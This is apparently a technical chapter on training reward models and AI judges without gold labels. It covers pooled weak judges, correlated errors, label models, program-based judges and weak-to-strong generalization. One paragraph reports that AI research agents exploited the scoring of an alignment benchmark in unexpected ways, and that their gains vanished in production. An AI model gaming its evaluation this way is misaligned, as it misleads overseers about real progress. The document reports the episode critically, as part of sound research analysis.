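For judgments of taste, a model can still learn from a copy of itself if people supply the missing information. Hong and colleagues gave one copy of a model a human annotator's one- or two-sentence explanation of each preference, and trained a second copy, without the explanation, to match the first copy's word-by-word probabilities. If the annotator had written that an answer was difficult to read, for instance, the first copy put nearly all its probability on readability as the next criterion to name, while the second still spread its probability over several. On subjective categories, judges trained this way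 scored 2 to 9 points higher than judges rewarded only for correct verdicts, and on objective categories the two did about equally well.

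## Labels pooled from many weak judges

Developers without human labels or known answers can pool the verdicts of several judges. Averaging one judge's verdicts over both response orders cancels only its position bias, whereas a second judge may not share the first one's other biases either. The gain depends on how different the judges' mistakes are, and the strongest language models make many of the same ones. The PAJAMA experiment used small programs as judges instead of language models. On RewardBench, reward models trained on the programs' pooled verdicts beat those trained on GPT-4's verdicts but scored more than 20 points below GPT-4o.

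### What a vote gains and shared mistakes take away

Suppose five judges are each right on 70% of pairs and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

majority accuracy = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 83.7%

With eleven such judges the figure is 92%.

If three of the five judges are copies of one model, they always vote together and decide every pair. The majority is then right 70% of the time, no more often than a single judge. Counting the copies as one vote would leave three independent judges, whose majority is right 78.4% of the time.

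Real panels fall between these cases. If the mistakes of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the panel carries about as much information as this many independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five judges with a correlation ρ of 0.4 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.4), or about 1.9, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.5.

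The formula describes how much the panel's average error rate varies by chance. It doesn't predict the accuracy of a vote. In the example with three copies, the average correlation is 0.3 and the effective number of judges is 2.3, but the vote is no more accurate than one judge.

Pooling labels from several judges helps a reward model mainly by reducing systematic errors, since training on many pairs already averages out random ones. If one judge in five wrongly prefers longer answers and the other four don't, the majority label is right and the reward model doesn't learn the preference. Sending each pair to one judge drawn at random would give the same result given enough pairs, because four in five labels on those pairs would be right. If most of the judges share the preference, the reward model learns it with either method.

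### How alike the best judges are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and their most common answer counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' mistakes was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

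On 1,000 RewardBench pairs, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges. Their majority vote scored 92.7%, below the best single model's 95.5%, while a simulated panel with independent mistakes scored 99.5%. Choosing models from different developers did little to help, since the two models in each of the three most similar pairs on the sentence questions came from different developers. Letting the judges reason first made their mistakes more alike. A vote is still somewhat useful to a developer who has no gold labels and so doesn't know which judge is best.

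Weaker judges differ more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
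| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The five small models would have reached 78% if their mistakes had been independent. Adding the small models to the six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel still scored slightly below the three strongest models alone. On 300 safety pairs, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%, though its lead over the other panels is small enough to be due to chance.

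Wrong test labels may explain part of the high correlation among strong judges. When a label is wrong, all the judges that get the pair right are marked wrong together. If 4% of the labels are wrong, judges that independently err on 4% of pairs will have a measured accuracy of 92% and a measured correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation, but they tested small open models, whose own mistakes far outnumber the wrong labels.

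Real panels can also include judges that behave somewhat like the three copies. The majority vote of a panel of open models was wrong on a set of 319 RewardBench 2 pairs, and removing one group of judges that made similar mistakes corrected it on 104 of them.

### Estimating reliability from agreement alone

A plain vote counts a poor judge as much as a good one. A label model is a statistical method that estimates each judge's accuracy without gold labels and weights the votes accordingly. Dawid and Skene published the classic version in 1979. It guesses the correct answers from the votes, estimates each judge's reliability from those guesses, uses the estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats. Snorkel, a software system from 2017, applies the same idea to training labels from many rough sources.

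The simplest case shows why agreement is enough. Define a judge's edge as twice its accuracy minus one, so that a judge who is always right has an edge of 1 and a guesser has 0. If two judges make their mistakes independently, then:

2 × (rate at which they agree) − 1 = edge of the first × edge of the second

Suppose judges A, B and C are each better than chance and make independent errors. A and B agree on 74% of pairs, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. A judge's edge is twice its accuracy minus 1. The product of two judges' edges equals twice their agreement rate minus 1, which is 0.48 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.12 for B and C. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of A's edge, 0.64, so A's edge is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 80% for B and 60% for C.

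The best weight for a judge with accuracy a is ln(a / (1 − a)), which is 2.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. A outweighs the other two together, so the weighted vote always follows A and is right 90% of the time. An unweighted majority vote would be right 87.6% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the judges are mostly better than guessing, because judges who are each wrong 80% of the time agree as often as judges who are each right 80% of the time. It also assumes conditional independence, which means that once the correct answer to a pair is given, knowing that one judge was wrong doesn't help predict whether another was.

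Shared mistakes break the second assumption, and can make the pooled labels less accurate than the best judge's. Suppose A is right 80% of the time, and B and C are copies of a model that is right 60% of the time. B and C always agree, and A agrees with each of them on 56% of pairs. The formula then estimates A's accuracy at 56% and the copies' at 100%. The label model therefore follows the copies and is right 60% of the time, and the votes contain no sign of the problem.

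A label model therefore adds little when the judges are strong language models. On Kohli's sentence questions, the Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7%, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote, and on RewardBench both scored 92.7%. *CARE*, by Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), tries to fix this by estimating two kinds of hidden influence on the judges' scores, the quality of the response and shared distractions such as length. Across 12 benchmarks, it reduced errors by up to 26.8% relative to other ways of pooling. By default, it treats the strongest influence that the judges share as quality. If the judges' shared preference for length were stronger, the method would measure length instead of quality, and Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings in such cases.

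Weighting judges helps more when their accuracy varies widely. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, pooled reward models and prompted judges to pick the best of many answers to mathematics and science questions. The individual judges' success rates differed by as much as 37.5 points. The team then trained a student with 400 million parameters on the pooled scores. The student was slightly less accurate than the pool, keeping 98.7% of its accuracy, but needed as little as 0.03% of its computation.

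### PAJAMA: programs as judges

Judges that are not language models might avoid the biases that language models share, and they cost almost nothing to run. In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) had GPT-4o write 52 Python programs that each score a response. One program might count headings and linking words such as "therefore", and another might measure how many words the response shares with the question. Some call small classifiers trained to detect factual errors or hate speech. Given two responses, each program votes for the one it scores higher, and Snorkel pools the votes.

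On the Prometheus dataset, the pooled verdict matched the official label about 59% of the time with three programs and 82.2% with all 52, which was 5.2 points better than a plain majority vote. GPT-4 produced the official labels, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-4.

The team then trained a reward model, based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, on the programs' labels and compared it with one trained on each dataset's original labels from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. On RewardBench, the models trained on the programs' labels scored 11 to 28 points lower on ordinary chat and 21 to 28 points lower on reasoning. They scored higher only on hard chat, and only for two of the three datasets. The programs cost about five cents, while the language models' labels cost $133 to $300.

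The second version, described in *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026), did better. It replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote 80 programs for each dataset, guided by ten criteria. Without the criteria, the programs largely repeated one another, and their pooled accuracy on the JudgeLM dataset was 66.6% instead of 81.1%. A program now abstains when its two scores are close. The team also used up to 500 labelled pairs per dataset to set the abstention thresholds and choose the best programs, keeping 8 to 21 of them. The second version therefore relies on outside labels, although fewer than a normal training set contains.

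| Agreement with the official labels | Source of those labels | Pooled programs | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 88.8% | 97.5% | 96.4% |
| PandaLM | people | 70.4% | 79.9% | 82.6% |
| MultiPref | people | 72.2% | 75.6% | 68.4% |
| Preference-700K | people and language models | 67.8% | 73.7% | 72.1% |
| All pairs | | 78.1% | 87.7% | 85.7% |

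The comparison omits GPT-4, whose labels trained the rival student models. GPT-4 would score 100% on the first two datasets by definition. Its successor, GPT-4.1, beat the programs on both human-labelled datasets, by 9.6 points on PandaLM and 3.4 on MultiPref. The programs beat GPT-5 on MultiPref, where the team had used 170 human-labelled pairs to help choose them.

Programs share mistakes too. In a separate test averaged over the five datasets, one randomly chosen program was right 62.1% of the time. Pooling 20 programs raised this to 71.1%, and pooling 50 raised it to 71.4%. Fifty judges that were each as accurate as the single program, but made independent mistakes, would together reach about 96%.

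### What the program-trained students learned

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as a reward model on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, once with GPT-4's labels and once with the programs' labels. The second column gives agreement with GPT-4 on new pairs from the same dataset, and the others give accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training pairs and labels | Same dataset | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | RewardBench average |
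|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, GPT-4 | 97.2% | 68.4% | 38.8% | 55.7% | 46.0% | 52.2% |
| Prometheus, programs | 92.2% | 79.3% | 30.0% | 60.6% | 53.4% | 55.8% |
| JudgeLM, GPT-4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 38.8% | 65.1% | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| JudgeLM, programs | 82.8% | 67.9% | 44.5% | 72.9% | 61.0% | 61.6% |

The program-trained students lead by 3.6 and 4.1 points on RewardBench. Writing the 80 programs cost about $7, while GPT-4's labels on 20,000 pairs cost roughly $300 to $360. The $7 excludes the 500 labelled pairs, which would add $7 to $9 at GPT-4's price and make the saving closer to twentyfold than fiftyfold. The programs can label more pairs from the same dataset at almost no cost.

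But the GPT-4-trained students were a weak baseline. Zhou and colleagues' plain student, the same model trained on half as many GPT-4o verdicts, averaged 70.3%, and GPT-4o itself averaged 82.4%. The choice of training pairs probably held back both kinds of student here. The student trained on Prometheus with the programs' labels scored lower than the untrained model did as a prompted judge.

The mathematics pairs in RewardBench account for 1.8 points of the program-trained student's 4.1-point lead on JudgeLM. The program-trained student scored 97.5% on these pairs and the other student scored 83.0%, but a student can get them right from style alone. On the code pairs, both students scored slightly under 50%.

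The program-trained students score lower than the GPT-4-trained ones on new pairs from their own dataset, by 5.0 points on Prometheus and 7.5 on JudgeLM, which is unsurprising because GPT-4 wrote those test labels. With Prometheus they also score 8.8 points lower on hard chat, mainly because of the pairs with an off-topic wrong answer. The program-trained student was right on 14.9% of these and the GPT-4-trained one on 39.6%. A program that counts shared words or headings is unlikely to detect that an answer is slightly off the subject.

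The programs also have their own biases. When the team reformatted one of two equally good answers with headings, bullet points and emojis, the pooled verdict changed on 23% of pairs, a higher rate than for any of the nine language-model judges tested. A developer can correct such a bias by editing the code. After a coding agent removed the bonuses for lists and headings, the rate fell to 14%, although the reformatted answer then won slightly more often overall. The students in the table learned from the unedited programs.

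### Did these students beat their own judge?

The judge here is the pool of programs, and the students trained on its labels matched GPT-4's labels more often than the pool did. On Prometheus, the student matched them 92.2% of the time and the pool 88.8%. On JudgeLM, the figures were 82.8% and 81.1%. Each test has 5,000 pairs, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap.

Part of the student's gain on Prometheus comes from correcting random errors. On 4.1% of those pairs, every program abstained and the team assigned a label by coin flip. A student that is right on 92% of such pairs gains 1.7 points over the coin, half of its lead. On JudgeLM, the programs abstained on under 1% of pairs, which accounts for about 0.3 points of the student's 1.7-point gain there. The rest may come from the student's ability to read, because a language model can detect that an answer makes no sense, while the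 programs measure only its length and vocabulary.

However, both results measure agreement with GPT-4, and Huang and colleagues did not run the pooled programs on RewardBench. It is therefore unknown whether the students were also more accurate than the pool on gold labels.

Programs and language models seem to make different mistakes. When the team sent the 32% of pairs on which the programs were least certain to OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, the combination scored 80.0%, compared with 78.1% for the programs alone and 75.0% for OLMo-2-7B alone. The team didn't train a reward model on these combined labels.

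### Agreement between models as a training reward

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) pooled models' answers instead of judges' verdicts. Several models solved each problem separately, and Liu treated the most common final answer as correct. The experiment had no reward model, but Liu used these consensus answers in place of a judge's labels to train a model that solves problems.

The model being trained wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Liu trained it on up to two solutions per problem whose answers matched the consensus of three other open models. For comparison, Liu repeated this with the model's own most common answer in place of the consensus, and then with the known answers.

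| Gain in accuracy (points) | Own most common answer | Consensus of other models | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH-500 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K | 3.7 | 5.7 | 1.7 |

Training the larger model on the consensus answers raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 8.5 points, about four fifths of the gain from training on known answers. Training it on its own majority answers raised the score by 9.0 points. The smaller model benefited more from the other models' answers, presumably because its own majority was more often wrong and training on it reinforced its mistakes. Liu trained each version only once, and known answers came last on GSM8K, which suggests that results vary by several points from run to run. The differences between the targets are therefore uncertain, especially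 at 7 billion parameters.

Consensus works better on mathematics problems than the effective number of independent votes suggests. Liu measured an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples of one model and 0.47 between models from different developers, which makes four votes equivalent to 1.3 and 1.7 independent votes, respectively. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, a majority vote over 32 samples from one model was right 43% of the time, while a vote over single answers from four models was right 70% of the time. Models that get a mathematics problem wrong tend to give different wrong answers, so two correct answers can be enough to win the vote.

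Liu gives a formula for the chance that a whole panel agrees on the same wrong answer. In its simplest form, it multiplies the chance that all M models are wrong by sᴹ, where s is the chance that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer. Suppose four models are all wrong together on 10% of problems. If s is 0.5, they agree on a wrong answer in 0.6% of cases. A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and the figure rises to 10%. In Liu's tests, four models agreed on a wrong answer for 0.4% of the MATH-500 problems, but for 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where wrong answers are limited to the listed options.

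## Reward models stronger than their supervisor

The programs in the PAJAMA experiment counted words and headings, while the student trained on their labels could interpret the text, and it matched GPT-4's labels more often than the programs did. This is an example of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model. The labeller in such experiments, called the weak supervisor, has the same role as the judge but is usually a small model fine-tuned on gold labels rather than a large prompted model.

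Reward models can become more accurate than their supervisors, but the gain is small. The most detailed study used students with 8 billion parameters and supervisors with 1 to 1.7 billion. On average, the students were 1.2 points more accurate than their supervisors on pairs from the training dataset and 2.4 points more accurate on pairs from other datasets.

### The experiment and the recovered gap

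Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the experiment at OpenAI. They wanted to know how well people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model supervising a large one as a stand-in. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train the small model on gold labels for half of a dataset. This is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half, and train the large model on those labels. This is the student.
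3. Train another copy of the large model on gold labels. Its accuracy is called the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to supervise a student model with 14 billion parameters on science questions. The supervisor was right 64.7% of the time and the student 77.9%. The ceiling, which is the student's accuracy when trained on gold labels, was 93.4%. The student therefore recovered 13.2 of the 28.7 points between its supervisor and the ceiling, or 46%.

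### Good results on language tasks, poor ones on preferences

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language tasks, such as answering questions about a text, almost all students beat their supervisors. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap with supervisors close to them in size and almost none of it with the smallest supervisors.

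The third task was to predict the preferences in the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student.

Burns and colleagues studied two possible limits on the recovery. One is that the student learns to imitate the supervisor, including its mistakes. On the preference data, the accuracy of students much larger than their supervisors often rose and then fell before they had seen every training pair once. Stopping training at peak accuracy raised the share of the gap recovered by about five points, but the researchers could find that peak only by checking against gold labels.

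Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to do so. The small supervisors' mistakes seem to have been hard for larger models to predict. To test what happens when imitation is easy, the team added the supervisor's verdict to the text of every question in the language tasks. This cut the average recovered gap from about 20% to almost zero.

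The other possible limit is how clearly the student already represents the concept being labeled. If it has already learned what makes an answer correct, even poor labels can be enough to get it to use that knowledge. Burns and colleagues did not settle why preferences were so much harder than the language tasks.

### Attempts to recover more

Burns and colleagues' best method for the language tasks was a confidence loss, which mixes the supervisor's label with the student's own verdict. Suppose the supervisor gives response A a probability p of being better. The student's verdict v is 1 if its own probability for A is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Training then uses this soft label instead of p:

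target = (1 − α)p + αv

Suppose the supervisor gives A a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.3, so it comes to prefer B. With α at 0.5 the target is 0.65, and the student still prefers A, though less strongly. This can stop the student from adopting the supervisor's mistakes, but it can also leave the student's own mistakes uncorrected. The team set the threshold so that half of the verdicts in each batch were 1, which keeps the student from giving the same answer every time.

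The confidence loss raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. But it doesn't always help. In Lang, Huang and Li's experiments with GPT-2 as supervisor, the loss raised the recovered gap from 46% to 61% on science questions but lowered it from 4% to −11% on yes/no questions about a text, so the student ended up less accurate than its supervisor.

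For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues got better results by first training the student, without labels, to write out the conversations and responses in the preference data, both good and bad. This recovered another 10 to 20 points of the gap. Also stopping training at the best moment brought the total to 30–40%, but a developer needs gold labels to find that moment. People or stronger models had written some of the responses, so the student may also have learned a little about good answers from the text itself. Training a series of increasingly large models, each supervised by the one before, helped in chess but not in reward modelling.

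Later work recovered much more on one chat dataset. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap, using a Qwen chatbot with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Qwen model with 4 billion. AI agents then reached 97% after five more days, for about $18,000. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 with access to an evaluation server, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Repeated scoring can fit a method to one test, and Anthropic reports that the agents also exploited the scoring in ways it had not expected. According to The Decoder's headline, the gains vanished in production.

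### When the gain is at least the disagreement

Two theories try to explain when a student will surpass its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider models that output a score, as reward models do. They measure a model's error as the average squared difference between its scores and the true ones. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's scores and the supervisor's after training. They prove that:

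student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. In the proof, each way of scoring responses is a point in space. The student can reach only some of these points, and training moves it to the reachable point closest to the supervisor. If the truth is also reachable, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

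Suppose two responses each deserve a score of 3, but the supervisor scores the longer one higher. The student's internal representation captures what a response says but not its length, so it has to give both the same score. The score that best fits the supervisor's two scores is their average.

| | Long response | Short response | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 3 | 3 | |
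| Supervisor | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Student | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.25 |

The student's scores differ from the supervisor's by 1.5 on each response, so the misfit is 1.5², or 2.25. The error falls by the same amount, from 2.5 to 0.25.

The proof assumes that the student can represent the true scores exactly, fits the supervisor's labels as well as possible, and has unlimited data. It also assumes that the student's possible scoring rules form a convex set, which means that any blend of two of them is also possible. The set is convex if developers train only the last layer of the network, but not in general if they train all of it. In experiments with artificial data, molecules and student essays, the gain was close to the misfit, even in some cases where the set was not convex.

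The most important assumption is that the student can represent the true scores. If the long response in the example really deserves a 5 and the short one a 2, the supervisor is perfect. The student still gives both 3.5, so the misfit of 2.25 is now the accuracy it has lost. A developer can measure the misfit without gold labels, but can't tell from it whether the student is more or less accurate than the supervisor.

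The theorem also concerns squared error, not the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly, and Charikar and colleagues do not extend it to classification. A student can have a lower squared error than its supervisor and still rank fewer pairs correctly. Suppose responses A and B deserve 3 and 2, and the supervisor scores them 5 and 3.5, which is too high for both but in the right order. If the student's knowledge fixes A's score at 3 but lets B's score take any value, it will copy the supervisor's 3.5 for B. Its mean squared error is then 1.1, against the supervisor's 3.1, as the theorem requires, but it ranks B above A.

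### When copying a mistake has a cost

The other theory, in Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan's *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), deals with verdicts directly. It starts from the idea that many inputs are near neighbours, such as different wordings of the same text. If the supervisor labels one wording wrongly and the others correctly, a student that treats all the wordings alike can copy the wrong label only by contradicting the right ones. So it matches more of the labels by giving every wording the correct one.

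Two conditions make this precise. One is that the student is consistent, meaning that it gives neighbouring inputs the same verdict. The other is called expansion, and a number c measures it. Any sizeable group of correctly labelled inputs must border on at least c times as large a share of the wrongly labelled ones. If c is 1, for instance, a group containing 10% of the correct labels has neighbours among at least 10% of the wrong ones. For a fully consistent student, Lang and colleagues prove that:

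student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the share of labels that are wrong, which must be below one half, and d is the share of labels the trained student disagrees with. The result holds only if d is at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4, and it guarantees that the student improves on the supervisor if d is also below 1.5cα.

For example, a supervisor might mislabel 200 of 1,000 pairs, where the pairs are 200 comparisons in five wordings each. If it mislabels one wording of every comparison, c is about 1. The best consistent student follows the other four labels, so it disagrees with 20% of the labels and makes no mistakes. The formula gives a limit of 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.5), or 10%, on the student's error, which is higher than its actual error of zero but half of the supervisor's error.

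If the supervisor instead mislabels all five wordings of 40 comparisons, no wrong label has a correctly labelled neighbour, so c is 0. The student can copy every mistake without penalty. It then agrees with every label, and both its error and the limit are 20%.

Random errors are the favourable case here because training averages them out. A preference for long answers is closer to the unfavourable case, because rewording a response seldom changes its length much. The protection also weakens if the student treats neighbours differently on a share u of inputs, which raises the limit by 2αu/(1 − 2α).

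Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews, with a crude rule in place of a supervisor model. The rule marked a review as positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and as negative if it appeared less often. A student whose only input is the words a review contains can reproduce this rule exactly, so it becomes no more accurate than the rule. To make the rule harder to copy, they trained a simple classifier on a language model's summary of each review. They used paraphrases as neighbours. The table gives the worst of five training runs.

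| | Wrong labels | Estimated c | Predicted limit on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The limits, which come from a tighter version of the formula, correctly predicted that the student would improve on the labels for negative reviews but did not guarantee any improvement for positive ones. To estimate c, however, the team needed to know which labels were wrong, and even then could only search for the least favourable group by trial and error. A developer who has only the supervisor's labels can't check the condition this way.

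### Six preference datasets and two families of models

The most detailed evidence on reward models comes from *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, May 2026). They used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters as the supervisor and one with 8 billion as the student, then repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion. They used three datasets about helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). The supervisor learned from the dataset's own labels on half of the training pairs and wrote soft labels for the other half. The student learned only from those soft labels.

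Le and colleagues then tested both models on new pairs from the same dataset and on the two other datasets in the same category. The datasets differ in their prompts, the length and origin of their responses, and their labelling methods. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so tests on that dataset measure agreement with another AI judge.

The table shows the student's lead over its supervisor, in points, averaged over three training runs. The two figures for other datasets are in the same order as the rows.

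| Training dataset | Llama, same dataset | Llama, other datasets | Qwen3, same dataset | Qwen3, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1.7 | 1.5 and 4.8 | −3.1 | 0.0 and 0.2 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.1 | 4.6 and 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.6 and 5.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.7 | 5.8 and 0.6 | −0.4 | 3.6 and 1.4 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 3.1 | 2.0 and 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 and 0.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.9 | 2.7 and 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 and 1.9 |
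| RAIL | 1.0 | 2.4 and 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 and 1.7 |

On the training dataset, the student beat its supervisor in nine of twelve cases. The Llama students led by 2.6 points on average, while the Qwen3 students trailed by 0.2. The test sets have 915 to 2,332 pairs, so a lead of less than two or three points in any one case could be chance.

Le and colleagues stress that success on the training dataset often fails to carry over to others. The students did lose accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, but so did their supervisors, and the students' lead was on average twice as large there. For example, the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 was right on 75.7% of new pairs from that dataset but only 54.4% of pairs from Anthropic Helpful, where its supervisor scored 53.0%. On Anthropic Helpful, a student trained on HelpSteer3's own labels scored 61.0%, and one trained on Anthropic Helpful's labels scored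 72.6%.

Most of that 18-point shortfall therefore comes from training on a dataset other than the test dataset, and about a third comes from the supervisor's labels. Across all 24 combinations of training and test dataset, the students scored 6.4 points below a model trained on the test dataset's own labels, and only 1.2 of those points are due to the supervisor's labels.

### Keeping the student close to its starting point

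Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on one dataset damages general knowledge that the student had before. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalises the student for moving away from it:

loss = preference loss + λ × (average squared distance between the two models' internal states)

The distance covers only the network's last layer and only the words of the responses. The team chose a weight λ of 0.0001 on HelpSteer3 with the Llama models and kept it for all other runs. The frozen copy made training about 14% slower and is not used afterward.

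The next table gives each training method's average lead over the supervisor. The bottom row shows the strong ceiling, a model trained on the datasets' own labels.

| Average lead over the supervisor, in points | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the supervisor's labels | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| With the confidence loss | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| With ANCHOR | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Trained on the datasets' own labels | 2.2 | 3.6 |

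The confidence loss, which greatly improved results on OpenAI's language tasks, did not help reward models here. Many preference pairs are close calls, and a method that pushes the student towards confident predictions may reinforce some of its guesses. ANCHOR about doubled the lead on the training dataset and made the students almost as accurate as those trained on the datasets' own labels.

Simpler ways of limiting the change also helped, but mostly less than ANCHOR. With the Llama models and HelpSteer3, a penalty on changes to the network's weights gave a lead of 2.7 points on the same dataset and 4.2 and 9.0 on the others, compared with 3.6, 8.2 and 7.9 for ANCHOR. Stopping training early and giving the student fewer trainable weights helped less. ANCHOR also helped students choose among four answers to a prompt. On UltraFeedback, Llama students trained with ANCHOR picked the best answer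 2.2 points more often than ordinary students, averaged over three training datasets.

Even with ANCHOR, the Qwen3 student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful. A student trained on HelpSteer3's own labels also scored below the supervisor there, by one point, so the two datasets may reflect different preferences. Le and colleagues note that the datasets differ in several ways, so the experiments do not prove that lost general knowledge was the cause.

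### A recovered gap of 1,537%

One of Le and colleagues' students, a Qwen3 model trained with the confidence loss on PKU-SafeRLHF, recovered 1,537.5% of the performance gap. Its accuracy was 89.20%, compared with 87.97% for its supervisor and 88.05% for the ceiling, so the percentage comes from dividing the student's gain of 1.23 points by the ceiling's gain of 0.08. On the test of 1,222 pairs, those gains amount to 15 pairs and one pair. If the ceiling had judged two more pairs correctly, the result would have been about 500%. The same student scored 0.4 points below its supervisor on Anthropic Harmless.

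The ratio is unreliable when gold labels barely improve on the supervisor's, which happened in several of the twelve cases. Averaging the accuracies before dividing gives a more stable ratio. In the table above, ordinary training recovered 1.2 of 2.2 points on the training dataset, or about 54%, while the confidence loss recovered about 29% and ANCHOR recovered slightly more than 100%.

Even 54% is far above OpenAI's 10%. The students in the 2026 study were released chatbots, already trained to give people useful answers, whereas OpenAI started from models that had only learned to predict text. The chatbots' earlier training may have made preferences easier to bring out, as OpenAI's extra writing practice did. The two studies also differ in model sizes, datasets and training methods, so the cause of the gap is uncertain.

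### When the judge is the stronger model

In ordinary distillation, developers train a small student on a larger judge's labels. Neither theorem depends on model size, so both still apply, but their conditions are harder to meet.

When Charikar and colleagues reversed the roles, using a well-informed supervisor and a limited student, the misfit matched the accuracy that the student lost rather than gained. In another experiment, they gave both networks little data for their initial training. The smaller network then learned the better representation, and the larger one behaved like the weak model. "Strong" in this theory therefore means having the better representation of the task, whatever the model's size.

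By that standard, some of the earlier successes were weak-to-strong cases. For example, the starting model for CheemsPreference's students was already slightly more accurate than GPT-4o on Chinese pairs before training.

When the judge has the better representation, the remedy is to make the student follow it more closely. A confidence loss encourages the student to disagree with its supervisor, which helps only if the student is often right when they differ. RM-Distiller, whose 3-billion-parameter student stayed below GPT-4o, trained the student to match the judge more closely in both how strongly it prefers one answer over another and how it words its own answers.

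Of these arguments, Lang and colleagues' holds up best when the judge is stronger than the student. A strong judge's mistakes can also lie among correct verdicts on similar pairs, and a consistent small student can also find them hard to copy. But the student has less room for errors of its own. With c = 1, the formula guarantees an improvement on a judge that is wrong on 30% of pairs if the student disagrees with it on no more than 40%. If the judge is wrong on 10%, the limit is 15%, and a small student may exceed that because it is weaker.

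JudgeLM-33B disagreed with GPT-4 on about 11% of validation pairs, and GPT-4 disagreed with the human annotator on 15.5%. If the annotator's labels are correct and the student is fully consistent, the formula predicts an improvement for any c above roughly 0.47, but nobody has measured c for these pairs.

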